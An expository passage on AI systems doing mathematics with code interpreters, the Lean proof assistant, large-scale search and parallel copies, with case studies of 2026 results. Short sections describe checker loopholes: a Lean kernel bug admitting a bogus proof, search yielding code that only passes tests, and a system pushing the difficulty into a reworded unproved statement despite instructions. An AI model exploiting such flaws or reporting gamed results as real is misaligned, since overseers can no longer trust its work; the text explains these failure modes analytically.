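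All these models are well behind GPT-6 Astra, so the lengths at which they failed are out of date. But newer models still draw each token from a probability distribution, so a lower error rate only increases the length at which they fail. Software around the model can increase it much further. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had a small model solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with discs on three pegs, for 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their software asked the model for each move repeatedly until one answer had a clear lead in votes, and the full solution had no errors. They had told the model the strategy, so this tested only execution. Ordinary code can solve the same puzzle in well under a second.

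### Letting a program do the calculation

In practice a system with a code interpreter rarely has to multiply at all. Suppose a user owes $200,000 at 6% interest a year, charged monthly, pays $1,500 a month and wants to know how long the loan will last. The model writes a short program:

```python
balance, months = 200_000, 0
while balance > 0:
    balance = balance * 1.005 - 1500
    months += 1
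print(months)
```

The harness passes this text to a Python interpreter, which runs it. The first payment leaves a balance of $199,500.00, and the second leaves $198,997.50. The 220th leaves about $406, so the loop runs once more and the program prints 221. The harness adds "221" to the context window, and the model generates a reply that the loan will take 18 years and five months to repay.

The calculation has 442 multiplications and subtractions. A model that did them itself, getting each one right 99.9% of the time, would finish without error about 64% of the time. If it writes a Python program instead, it has to get only five lines right, and the program would be the same length for a 300-year loan. Python normally rounds to about 16 significant digits, so the arithmetic isn't perfectly exact, but the rounding follows fixed rules, and the program can use exact fractions where necessary.

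With a solver, the model only has to write down conditions, such as which lectures may not overlap, and the solver either finds an arrangement that satisfies them or proves that none exists. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to study when the numbers from 1 to n can be split into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². The solver found a split for n = 7,824 and proved that none exists for n = 7,825. The proof took up 200 terabytes, too much for any team of people to write by hand.

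### How Lean checks a proof

Most mathematics isn't calculation, so running a program to the end doesn't settle it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. After the referees' verdict on his proof of the Kepler conjecture, he started a project to check it by computer. The project ran from January 2003 to August 2014.

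Lean, the proof assistant that most AI systems now use, is also a programming language. This is a complete theorem with its proof:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines state that if a and b are natural numbers and each is twice some number, then a + b is also twice some number. The other lines prove that if k is half of a and m is half of b, then k + m is half of a + b, using substitution and the distributive law (Nat.mul_add in Lean's library).

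A large part of Lean translates such shorthand into a minimal logical language in which every step is explicit. A small program called the kernel then checks those steps. In this proof, it confirms that k + m is a natural number, that the two assumptions permit the substitutions, and that the distributive law, which has its own checked proof, turns 2(k + m) into 2k + 2m. If the model had given k × m instead, Lean would have reported an error.

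The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or a model wrote it, and however many failed versions came before it. A system can therefore generate thousands of attempts and keep whatever passes. But the kernel itself has to be correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, present in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, that let a few-line bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem pass. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that models have become very good at finding such bugs, but that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless somebody asked it to.

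Lean's developers fixed the bugs and encouraged others to write separate checkers, since two independent programs are unlikely to have the same flaw. There are now 36. Breitner's checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal systems had solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid with constant density:

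∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0,

where ν is the viscosity and f an outside force. The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

A proof of any one of four statements would settle the official problem. Statements A and B say that without an outside force a fluid's motion always stays smooth, in unlimited space or in a repeating box. C and D say that smooth motion can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D. Its solution starts from a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite. The agents needed about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. The result meets the official terms,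 though OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. It leaves open whether smooth motion can break down with no force acting on the fluid.

OpenAI's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, formalises both statements for every positive viscosity. It also formalises a related result on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity; this result assumes no outside force. The repository uses a version of Lean that includes the fix for the bug above.

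On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but the Lean check does not verify the proof in the paper.

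### The 722 manuscripts

On the same day, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most results followed a single fixed procedure and took on average as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

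A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more because of faults in their proofs, statements, assumptions or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Sign errors are a common human mistake, and Lean would normally reject a proof that contained one, but none of the three papers had a Lean version.

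Around 45% of the other OpenAI papers came with some Lean code. In his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard explains that readers should ask whether the formal statement correctly translates the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement rather than a different one, and whether the proof exploits a flaw in Lean. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically checked OpenAI's papers for these problems.

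The number with Lean code is also larger than the number of main theorems proved in Lean. Buzzard, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), counts 290 theorems with code and finds that in about 38 cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof, so more than half of the release depends on human readers.

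International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some very large claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, and a solution of the free group factor problem, which dates from the 1940s. Mathematicians had not confirmed either one as of early October. A third claim was that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. A different proof now gives that statement much better support.

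### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have a real part of exactly 1/2. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end and that he was presenting the argument before mastering the mathematics around it.

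Nobody could read such a proof in a day, but the next day the communities around Lean and Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, declared it correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers each of Buzzard's questions. The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had checked it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem is the one in Mathlib. Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers accepted the proof.

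Andrew Sutherland of MIT also verified that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and that it covers a more general version for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

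The table summarises the standing of the main claims at the beginning of December 2026.

| Claim | Formalised in Lean? | Response of mathematicians and physicists |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breakdown with a smooth force | Yes, both official statements | Lean proof probably sound, but different from the paper's |
| The 722 manuscripts | About 42% of main results | Three withdrawn, 14 revised, most not yet reviewed |
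| Local smoothing conjecture, on how waves concentrate | Yes, according to OpenAI | Open to review |
| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on the speed of algorithms | Yes, according to OpenAI | Review by three named specialists |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics | Yes, about a million lines | Accepted by five physicists whom OpenAI convened |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes, 17 million lines | Accepted by the Lean and Mathlib communities |

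OpenAI announced the three results in the middle of the table on 26 October. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026), OpenAI formalised the results on local smoothing and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, each within a day of the proof. Genewein and colleagues list the Exponential Time Hypothesis result as a candidate refutation, which is the right term until specialists have finished checking it.

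### What exactness leaves open

Alpöge's 17 million lines are trustworthy because people need to read only one of them closely. In slightly simplified form, Mathlib's statement is:

```lean
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

For every complex number s, if the function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the known exceptions, then the real part of s is 1/2. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the usual function has no value at 1, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

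Some of Lean's conventions make it easy to mistranslate a conjecture. For example, 1 divided by 0 is 0, and among the natural numbers 3 − 5 is also 0. A translator who forgets this can turn a hard conjecture into a false or trivial statement. A translator may also write conditions that no object satisfies, which makes the theorem vacuously true and easy to prove. Lean's kernel accepts such a proof because it checks only that the proof fits the formal statement, not that the statement matches what the translator meant.

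The risk that a formal statement doesn't match the intended problem grows with the number of definitions behind it. The physicists who examined the Yang–Mills result checked that its formal statement matched the official problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. Their method is reasonable, but it relies entirely on five people having read the statement correctly. The result also covers only half of the prize problem, leaving out the half that concerns the masses of the particles.

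Software verification has the same weak point. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes translating cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and having AI systems prove that it meets its specification. Lean's kernel checks every proof and rejects incorrect ones, but it can't detect mistakes in the translation or the specification, because the proof shows only that the Lean version meets the specification as written.

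An exact program can also calculate the wrong thing. The loan above takes 221 months if the bank charges a twelfth of 6% every month. If 6% is instead the effective yearly rate, the monthly rate is 1.06^(1/12) − 1, or about 0.487%, and the loan takes 216 months. Both programs run without error, and the only way to know which is right is to read the contract. The Navier–Stokes result is another example. No real fluid reaches infinite speed, so if the equations break down, they no longer describe the fluid.

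A checker also does not establish that a result is new. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit.

Some questions are beyond any exact method. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Other statements, such as the continuum hypothesis about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of set theory. Faster computers and better models cannot remove these limits, which apply equally to people.

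Far more often, a method exists but needs too much computation. A puzzle with 300 yes-or-no variables has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible answers. Good solvers skip nearly all of them on many practical problems but can take impossibly long on others. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that the worst cases of one standard type of puzzle always require exponential time. OpenAI's disproof, if it holds, would rule out that barrier, but it would not automatically provide a fast method for any practical problem.

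### Mathematicians with the same software

Anyone can run Lean and Python on a laptop, so the model has no advantage in pure calculation over an expert who uses the same tools.

Proof assistants have helped mathematicians in the same way. In 2020 Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, asked for a formal check of a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he still had small doubts about it. According to slides from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, making only minor corrections. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who works with Alpöge on fluids, held back one of his results in September because the Lean check had not finished, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

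The two sides differ in how long they take to write the formal proof. Hales's project took more than eleven years. Buzzard has led an effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, on a five-year grant. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents formalised the theorem in eleven days, with 13 million lines of code. Buzzard compiled the code himself and says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The comparison isn't quite fair to him, since his project also aims to produce a library that other people can use, but the difference between years and days is far too large for that aim to explain.

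This speed also affects which proofs mathematicians can trust quickly. On the day Alpöge published, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, a 900-page draft written without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still working through it. Lean could check Masullo's proof as quickly as it checked Alpöge's, but somebody would first have to write the 900 pages in code, which would probably take a team years without AI.

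## Search through many candidate answers

In search, a program generates many candidate answers, and a checker, which can be any automatic procedure, accepts or rejects each one. For example, a program can generate thousands of proofs and keep those that Lean accepts. Search counts as a component because engineers can change the number of candidates without changing the model's weights.

People search too, but on a small scale. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked chess masters to think aloud, found in the 1940s that they typically examined a few dozen positions before a move.

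### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then all of k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a system has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try (p = 0.01) and can make 300 tries overnight (k = 300), it has about a 95% chance of solving the problem by morning. A person who needed a week for each try would take almost six years to make that many.

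Real tries are not independent, because they come from the same weights and usually start from the same prompt. A misconception that ruins one try can ruin them all. Suppose that a model has an average success rate of 1% on 100 problems. If the rate is the same for every problem, 300 tries at each will solve about 95 of them. But if the model always solves one problem and never solves the other 99, 300 tries at each will still solve only one.

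The system also has to recognise the right answer. In the example above, 300 tries produce about three right answers and 297 wrong ones, and picking one at random brings the chance of success back to 1%. Suppose that a checker accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

When 1% of tries are right (p = 0.01) and a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, only 17% of the answers it accepts are right. If it accepts only 0.1% of wrong answers, that share rises to 91%. But if only one try in a million is right, 99.9% of the answers that even the stricter checker accepts are wrong. Harder problems therefore need stricter checkers as well as more tries.

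In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues measured both effects. On a set of software repairs, where tests can check the answer, a model's success rate rose from 15.9% with one try to 56% with 250. On mathematics problems without a checker, they chose answers by majority vote or with a scoring model. The results stopped improving after a few hundred tries, even though further tries produced right answers to more of the problems. Those models are old now, but stronger ones still have trouble picking out their right answers when these are rare.

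### AlphaZero

A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average. Looking ten moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, means examining 35¹⁰, or about 2.8 quadrillion, positions. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in full in 2018, examined about 60,000 positions a second and would have needed nearly 1,500 years. If only three moves in each position deserve attention, identifying them is difficult but reduces the search to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, positions, which would take AlphaZero about a second.

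AlphaZero uses a neural network for this. Given a position s, the network outputs a probability P(s, a) for each move a and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The program then builds a tree of possible continuations. On each pass, it starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

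Here Q(s, a) is the average result of earlier passes that took the move, N(s) is the number of passes through the position, N(s, a) is the number of those passes that took the move, and c sets how much the program explores. When a pass reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the program updates the averages of all the moves that led there.

In an invented position after 100 passes, with c = 1, move A has an average result of 0.5, a probability of 0.6 and 80 passes, so its total is 0.5 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.57. Move B has an average of 0.4, a probability of 0.2 and only 4 passes, so its total is 0.4 + 0.2 × 10/5, or 0.8. The next pass follows B because the program still has little evidence about it.

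The results of the search also train the network. AlphaZero began with random weights and the rules of chess, then played 44 million games against itself, with 800 passes for each move. Training moved the network's estimates towards the actual results of the games, and its move probabilities towards the moves the search had followed most often. Because the search usually improves on the network's first guess, the network gradually learned to produce immediately what had previously taken 800 passes, and later searches started from better guesses.

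In a game like chess, the rules serve as the checker because they determine who has won. Most lines in a search stop long before checkmate, so the search uses the network's estimate of the result instead. This works because the network's estimates have been corrected against the results of millions of finished games.

In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second, a thousand times as many as AlphaZero, so AlphaZero's better guidance about which moves to search more than made up for searching fewer positions. Testing either program against the human champion was unnecessary because chess programs had surpassed the best human players years earlier.

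*We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* explains this lead by noting that people judge positions reasonably well but are poorly suited to exploring thousands of separate lines, while a program can do both. The explanation is convincing, but the essay also claims that programs truly outclassed people only once they had neural networks, and the dates contradict this. In 2005 Hydra, which judged positions using hand-written rules, beat Michael Adams, one of the world's ten best players, by 5½ to ½, and Stockfish had no neural network until 2020.

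### Playing without search

The clearest test of removing search comes from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for the board game Go. With search, it had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. When its network played alone, choosing the move with the highest probability, its rating was 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the program that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015. If the Elo scale is accurate over so large a gap, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 200,000 against the full system.

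In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison in chess. AlphaZero's network was rated 1,620 when it chose the most probable move, and 2,502 with 400 passes of search. They also trained a larger network to play without search. It reached 2,299 in the same tournament and 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is about grandmaster level there.

So a system can match very strong human players in fast games without searching during play. But the larger network learned from 15 billion evaluations by Stockfish, which does search. Much of the search happened before the games began, and the network's weights stored part of what that search had found.

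Search makes chess programs far stronger than an unaided grandmaster, but people who use these programs gain much the same advantage. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult an engine, nearly all games between the best players now end in a draw.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to mathematics. Unfinished proofs replace positions, proof steps replace moves, and the system wins when Lean accepts the complete proof. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each, and every proof that Lean accepted was used to train it further. During the competition, the system continued to train on variations of the problem it was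 trying to solve.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants had solved. A separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. The conditions favoured the programs, because people had translated the problems into Lean for them and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two 4.5-hour sessions. The result was remarkable for 2024, but the best contestants still scored higher.

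Google DeepMind's announcement gives no score for AlphaProof's network without search. The experimental OpenAI model that scored 35 points a year later used no proof assistant, so Lean-guided search is evidently not the only way to solve such problems.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, searches among computer programs. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring function. The system then repeats four steps:

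- it picks a few earlier programs from a database, favouring high scores but keeping some variety;
- it shows them to a language model and asks for a change to the code;
- it runs the changed program and computes its score;
- it adds promising programs to the database, where later rounds can build on them.

The best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Its language model got there indirectly, by repeatedly rewriting a program that searches for such methods numerically. Each version's score depended on how few multiplications it could reach. Anyone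 can check the result exactly by multiplying out the terms.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. The problems had a score to improve, which suits the system, but the best known answers came from whole research fields, a much higher human standard than a single expert. Genewein and colleagues also cite AlphaEvolve's improvements to circuits in production chips.

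A run typically needs thousands of samples from the language model. To test how much evolution helps, Novikov and colleagues had the model start from the same program every time instead of building on its best programs so far. Results were clearly worse on both tasks they tested, matrix multiplication and packing spheres around a central sphere.

### Proof search with a stronger model

AlphaEvolve's method needs scores that can improve gradually, but Lean gives no partial score to an unfinished proof. AlphaProof Nexus, the system described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026), works around this by having a cheap model compare unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, then turning the comparisons into Elo ratings. A language model writes a proof with gaps and revises it using Lean's error messages.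 It can also pass a gap to AlphaProof, which may prove the missing statement, disprove it or fail.

They ran the full system on 353 statements drawn from the many hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. It settled nine, at a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) give a stricter count in *FrontierMath Erdős*, where the nine statements belong to seven problems and only four of those are unambiguously resolved.

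Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried simpler designs on the same nine problems. A plain loop between a language model and Lean, without evolution or AlphaProof, solved all nine when given 100 attempts at each. The full system cost between a half and a fifth as much on two of the harder problems, and about twice as much on most of the others. AlphaProof's own tree search solved none of the nine, and neither did the plain loop with smaller language models. The comparison somewhat favours the full system, because the nine were chosen on the basis that it had solved them. Even so, the quality of the model proposing the steps mattered more on these problems than the form of the search.

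### Sixty-eight open problems

A list of solved problems is little help in estimating success rates unless it includes the failures. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed in early 2026 that 1 to 2% had succeeded, mostly on easier problems. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, warned that a problem may have stayed open for 50 years only because nobody seriously tried it, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*.

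The same information is missing for the ten results that OpenAI announced in August. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* estimates that the tokens for the ten solutions cost $2,000. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI admitted to failures on other major problems and didn't disclose how many there were or what they cost.

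Epoch AI designed FrontierMath Erdős to count every attempt. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof that Lean accepted. The models had no internet access but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

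GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Astra solved five across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
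| 74, on colouring infinite networks | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126, on prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1, on sets whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548, on trees inside networks | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571, on networks that avoid a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

The table is a good test of the repeated-trials formula. Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or 7.3%. If every attempt at every conjecture had that chance, the probability of 172 failures in a row would be about two in a million. The conjectures clearly have very different success rates, and numbers 74 and 126 were routine for Astra. The others may still be solvable, because three attempts at a conjecture with p = 0.01 would all fail 97% of the time. But at $300 per try, the 300 tries needed for a 95% chance of success would cost $90,000, and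 nobody can tell beforehand which conjectures have p = 0.01 and which have p = 0.

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution costs roughly $10,000 on average, since each attempt costs $300 and 3% succeed. That is cheap for a result of this quality, but the average is over the whole list, so spending $10,000 on one chosen conjecture may well produce nothing.

Conjecture 1, from 1931, was probably the oldest open Erdős problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers cannot be much smaller than 2ⁿ. Astra showed that, for any chosen factor, there is some n for which it can be smaller by that factor. The solution did not count towards the official score because it cost more than $300.

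The scores may understate what the models can do, since a model gets no credit for a correct idea until it has written the idea in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's 18-page proof about distances between points. The Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relies on.

By 29 October, the number of solved conjectures had risen to 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts solutions from anyone, with or without AI. Many came from OpenAI's October release of over 700 manuscripts. These solutions are evidence of rapid progress, but they do not come from a fixed budget, so they are not directly comparable to Astra's two.

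### When search fails

**The space is too large for the guidance.** A six-digit lock has a million combinations. If it clicks whenever a digit is right, nobody needs more than 60 tries, but if it only opens or stays shut, finding the combination may take all million. Lean resembles the second kind of lock, so the search has to rely on a model's sense of what looks promising. When AlphaProof Nexus failed, that sense had often been wrong. Its highest-rated attempts tended to put the whole difficulty into one unproved statement that slightly reworded the theorem, and telling the model not to do this did not prevent it.

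**The checker accepts something that isn't a solution.** Search finds loopholes the same way it finds answers. If one try in a thousand exploits a flaw in the checker, 300 tries have a 26% chance of including at least one such case, and 3,000 tries have a 95% chance. HorizonMath, another set of open problems, accepts a formula if its value agrees with a known number to many digits. A program could pass by writing out the digits, so HorizonMath needs a language model to reject such answers. AlphaProof Nexus found valid proofs for two Erdős statements in which "density" had the wrong technical meaning, and the researchers had to correct the statements and run it again.

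Proof checkers also accept proofs of results that are already known. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI executive claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but The Decoder reports that in one such earlier case the model had found an existing solution in the literature.

**Checking is slow or costly.** First Proof (2026) tests AI systems on research mathematics. It accepts proofs in ordinary prose, so thirty experts met for two days in October to grade five systems' answers to ten problems. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that uses far more computing on the same model, solved nine for $1,888. The two extra solutions could be luck. If they are not, they cost over $900 each, excluding the experts' time. Slower checks limit search even more. If a clinical trial takes two years and a company can run ten at a time, testing 300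 candidate drugs will take sixty years, however fast a model proposes them.

An AI system can generate a thousand research questions in an afternoon, but no procedure can check which one will matter in ten years. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that discovering the right intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them.

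These conditions give a rough way to sort intellectual work.

| Checker and guidance | Example | What more search is likely to bring |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, exact checker and good guidance | Choosing a chess move | Play far beyond any unaided person |
| Fast, exact checker but weak guidance | Settling a famous conjecture | Some successes, at an unpredictable cost |
| Fast checker with loopholes | Writing code to pass a set of tests | Working code mixed with code that only passes the tests |
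| Slow or costly checker | Finding a drug for a chronic disease | Better shortlists, while trials still set the pace |
| No agreed checker | Deciding what a field should study next | More proposals for people to choose from |

Many jobs combine several rows, and engineers often run a cheap check before an expensive one. If a simulation rejects 99% of 10,000 candidate molecules, a laboratory has to test only 100. But the simulation's errors limit the final result. If it wrongly rejects every molecule that would have worked, none of the 100 will work, and generating another 10,000 candidates will not help.

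## Speed and many copies working in parallel

A system can make 300 attempts at a problem overnight because it works quickly and in many copies at once. Speed and copying also help with work that involves no search, such as reading contracts or translating software. A faster system finishes every part of a job sooner, while extra copies only speed up the parts that can be done in parallel.

### Ten bits a second

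In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people act at a rate of about 10 bits a second. An expert typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. The fastest blindfolded Rubik's cube solvers memorise a scrambled cube in about five and a half seconds before solving it. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or about 65 bits, so they memorise roughly 12 bits a second.

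Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that the estimate of 10 bits a second is too low for the brain because it leaves out the constant fine control of muscles that typing and even sitting upright require. They are right about the brain, but deliberate choices are the better comparison for a language model. Bits also don't measure the quality of a choice, which is a bigger drawback. Choosing one of 35 legal chess moves takes about five bits, whether the move wins or loses the game.

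People also struggle to make two decisions at once. In a classic experiment, a person has to respond to a tone and, a fraction of a second later, to a picture. The second response comes late because the person can't choose it until they have chosen the first.

A team can follow many lines of thought, but its members have to keep one another informed. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system, pointed out in 1975 that n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of five has 10 pairs and a team of fifty has 1,225. Training new members also takes up their colleagues' time, so hiring more programmers can delay a late project further.

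### How fast and how many

Most large models generate roughly 50 to 200 tokens a second for one user. Smaller models on specialised chips can be much faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, for example, exceeded 1,000 tokens a second when it came out in February 2026. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes about 4,500 words a minute, 19 times as fast as an average adult reads. That is about 400 bits a second by Zheng and Meister's method, 40 times the typist's rate. However, the model doesn't necessarily think 40 times as fast, because it may need thousands of tokens of reasoning to reach a conclusion that a person sees at a glance.

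Running more copies of a model is usually easier than making one copy faster. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve dozens of conversations at once. A single conversation can't share a reading among its own tokens in the same way, because each token depends on the one before. Spreading the model over more chips speeds up a single copy only up to a point, because the chips have to exchange data at every layer.

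### Amdahl's law

Suppose an agent takes ten hours to write a report. It spends nine hours reading documents and one hour planning and writing, and only the reading can be divided among copies. With 50 copies, the reading takes 11 minutes and the whole job takes 71 minutes instead of 600. Amdahl's law gives the same speed-up, 1/((1 − f) + f/n), where f is the fraction of the work that can be divided and n is the number of copies. With f = 0.9 and n = 50, this is 1/(0.1 + 0.018), or about 8.5. Adding more copies cannot raise the speed-up above ten, because the planning and writing still take an hour.

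| Share of the work that is divisible | 5 copies | 50 copies | 1,000 copies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 33.6 | 91.0 | 100 |

Faster copies have no such limit, unless they have to wait for something else. If each of the 50 copies also ran ten times as fast, the report would take seven minutes.

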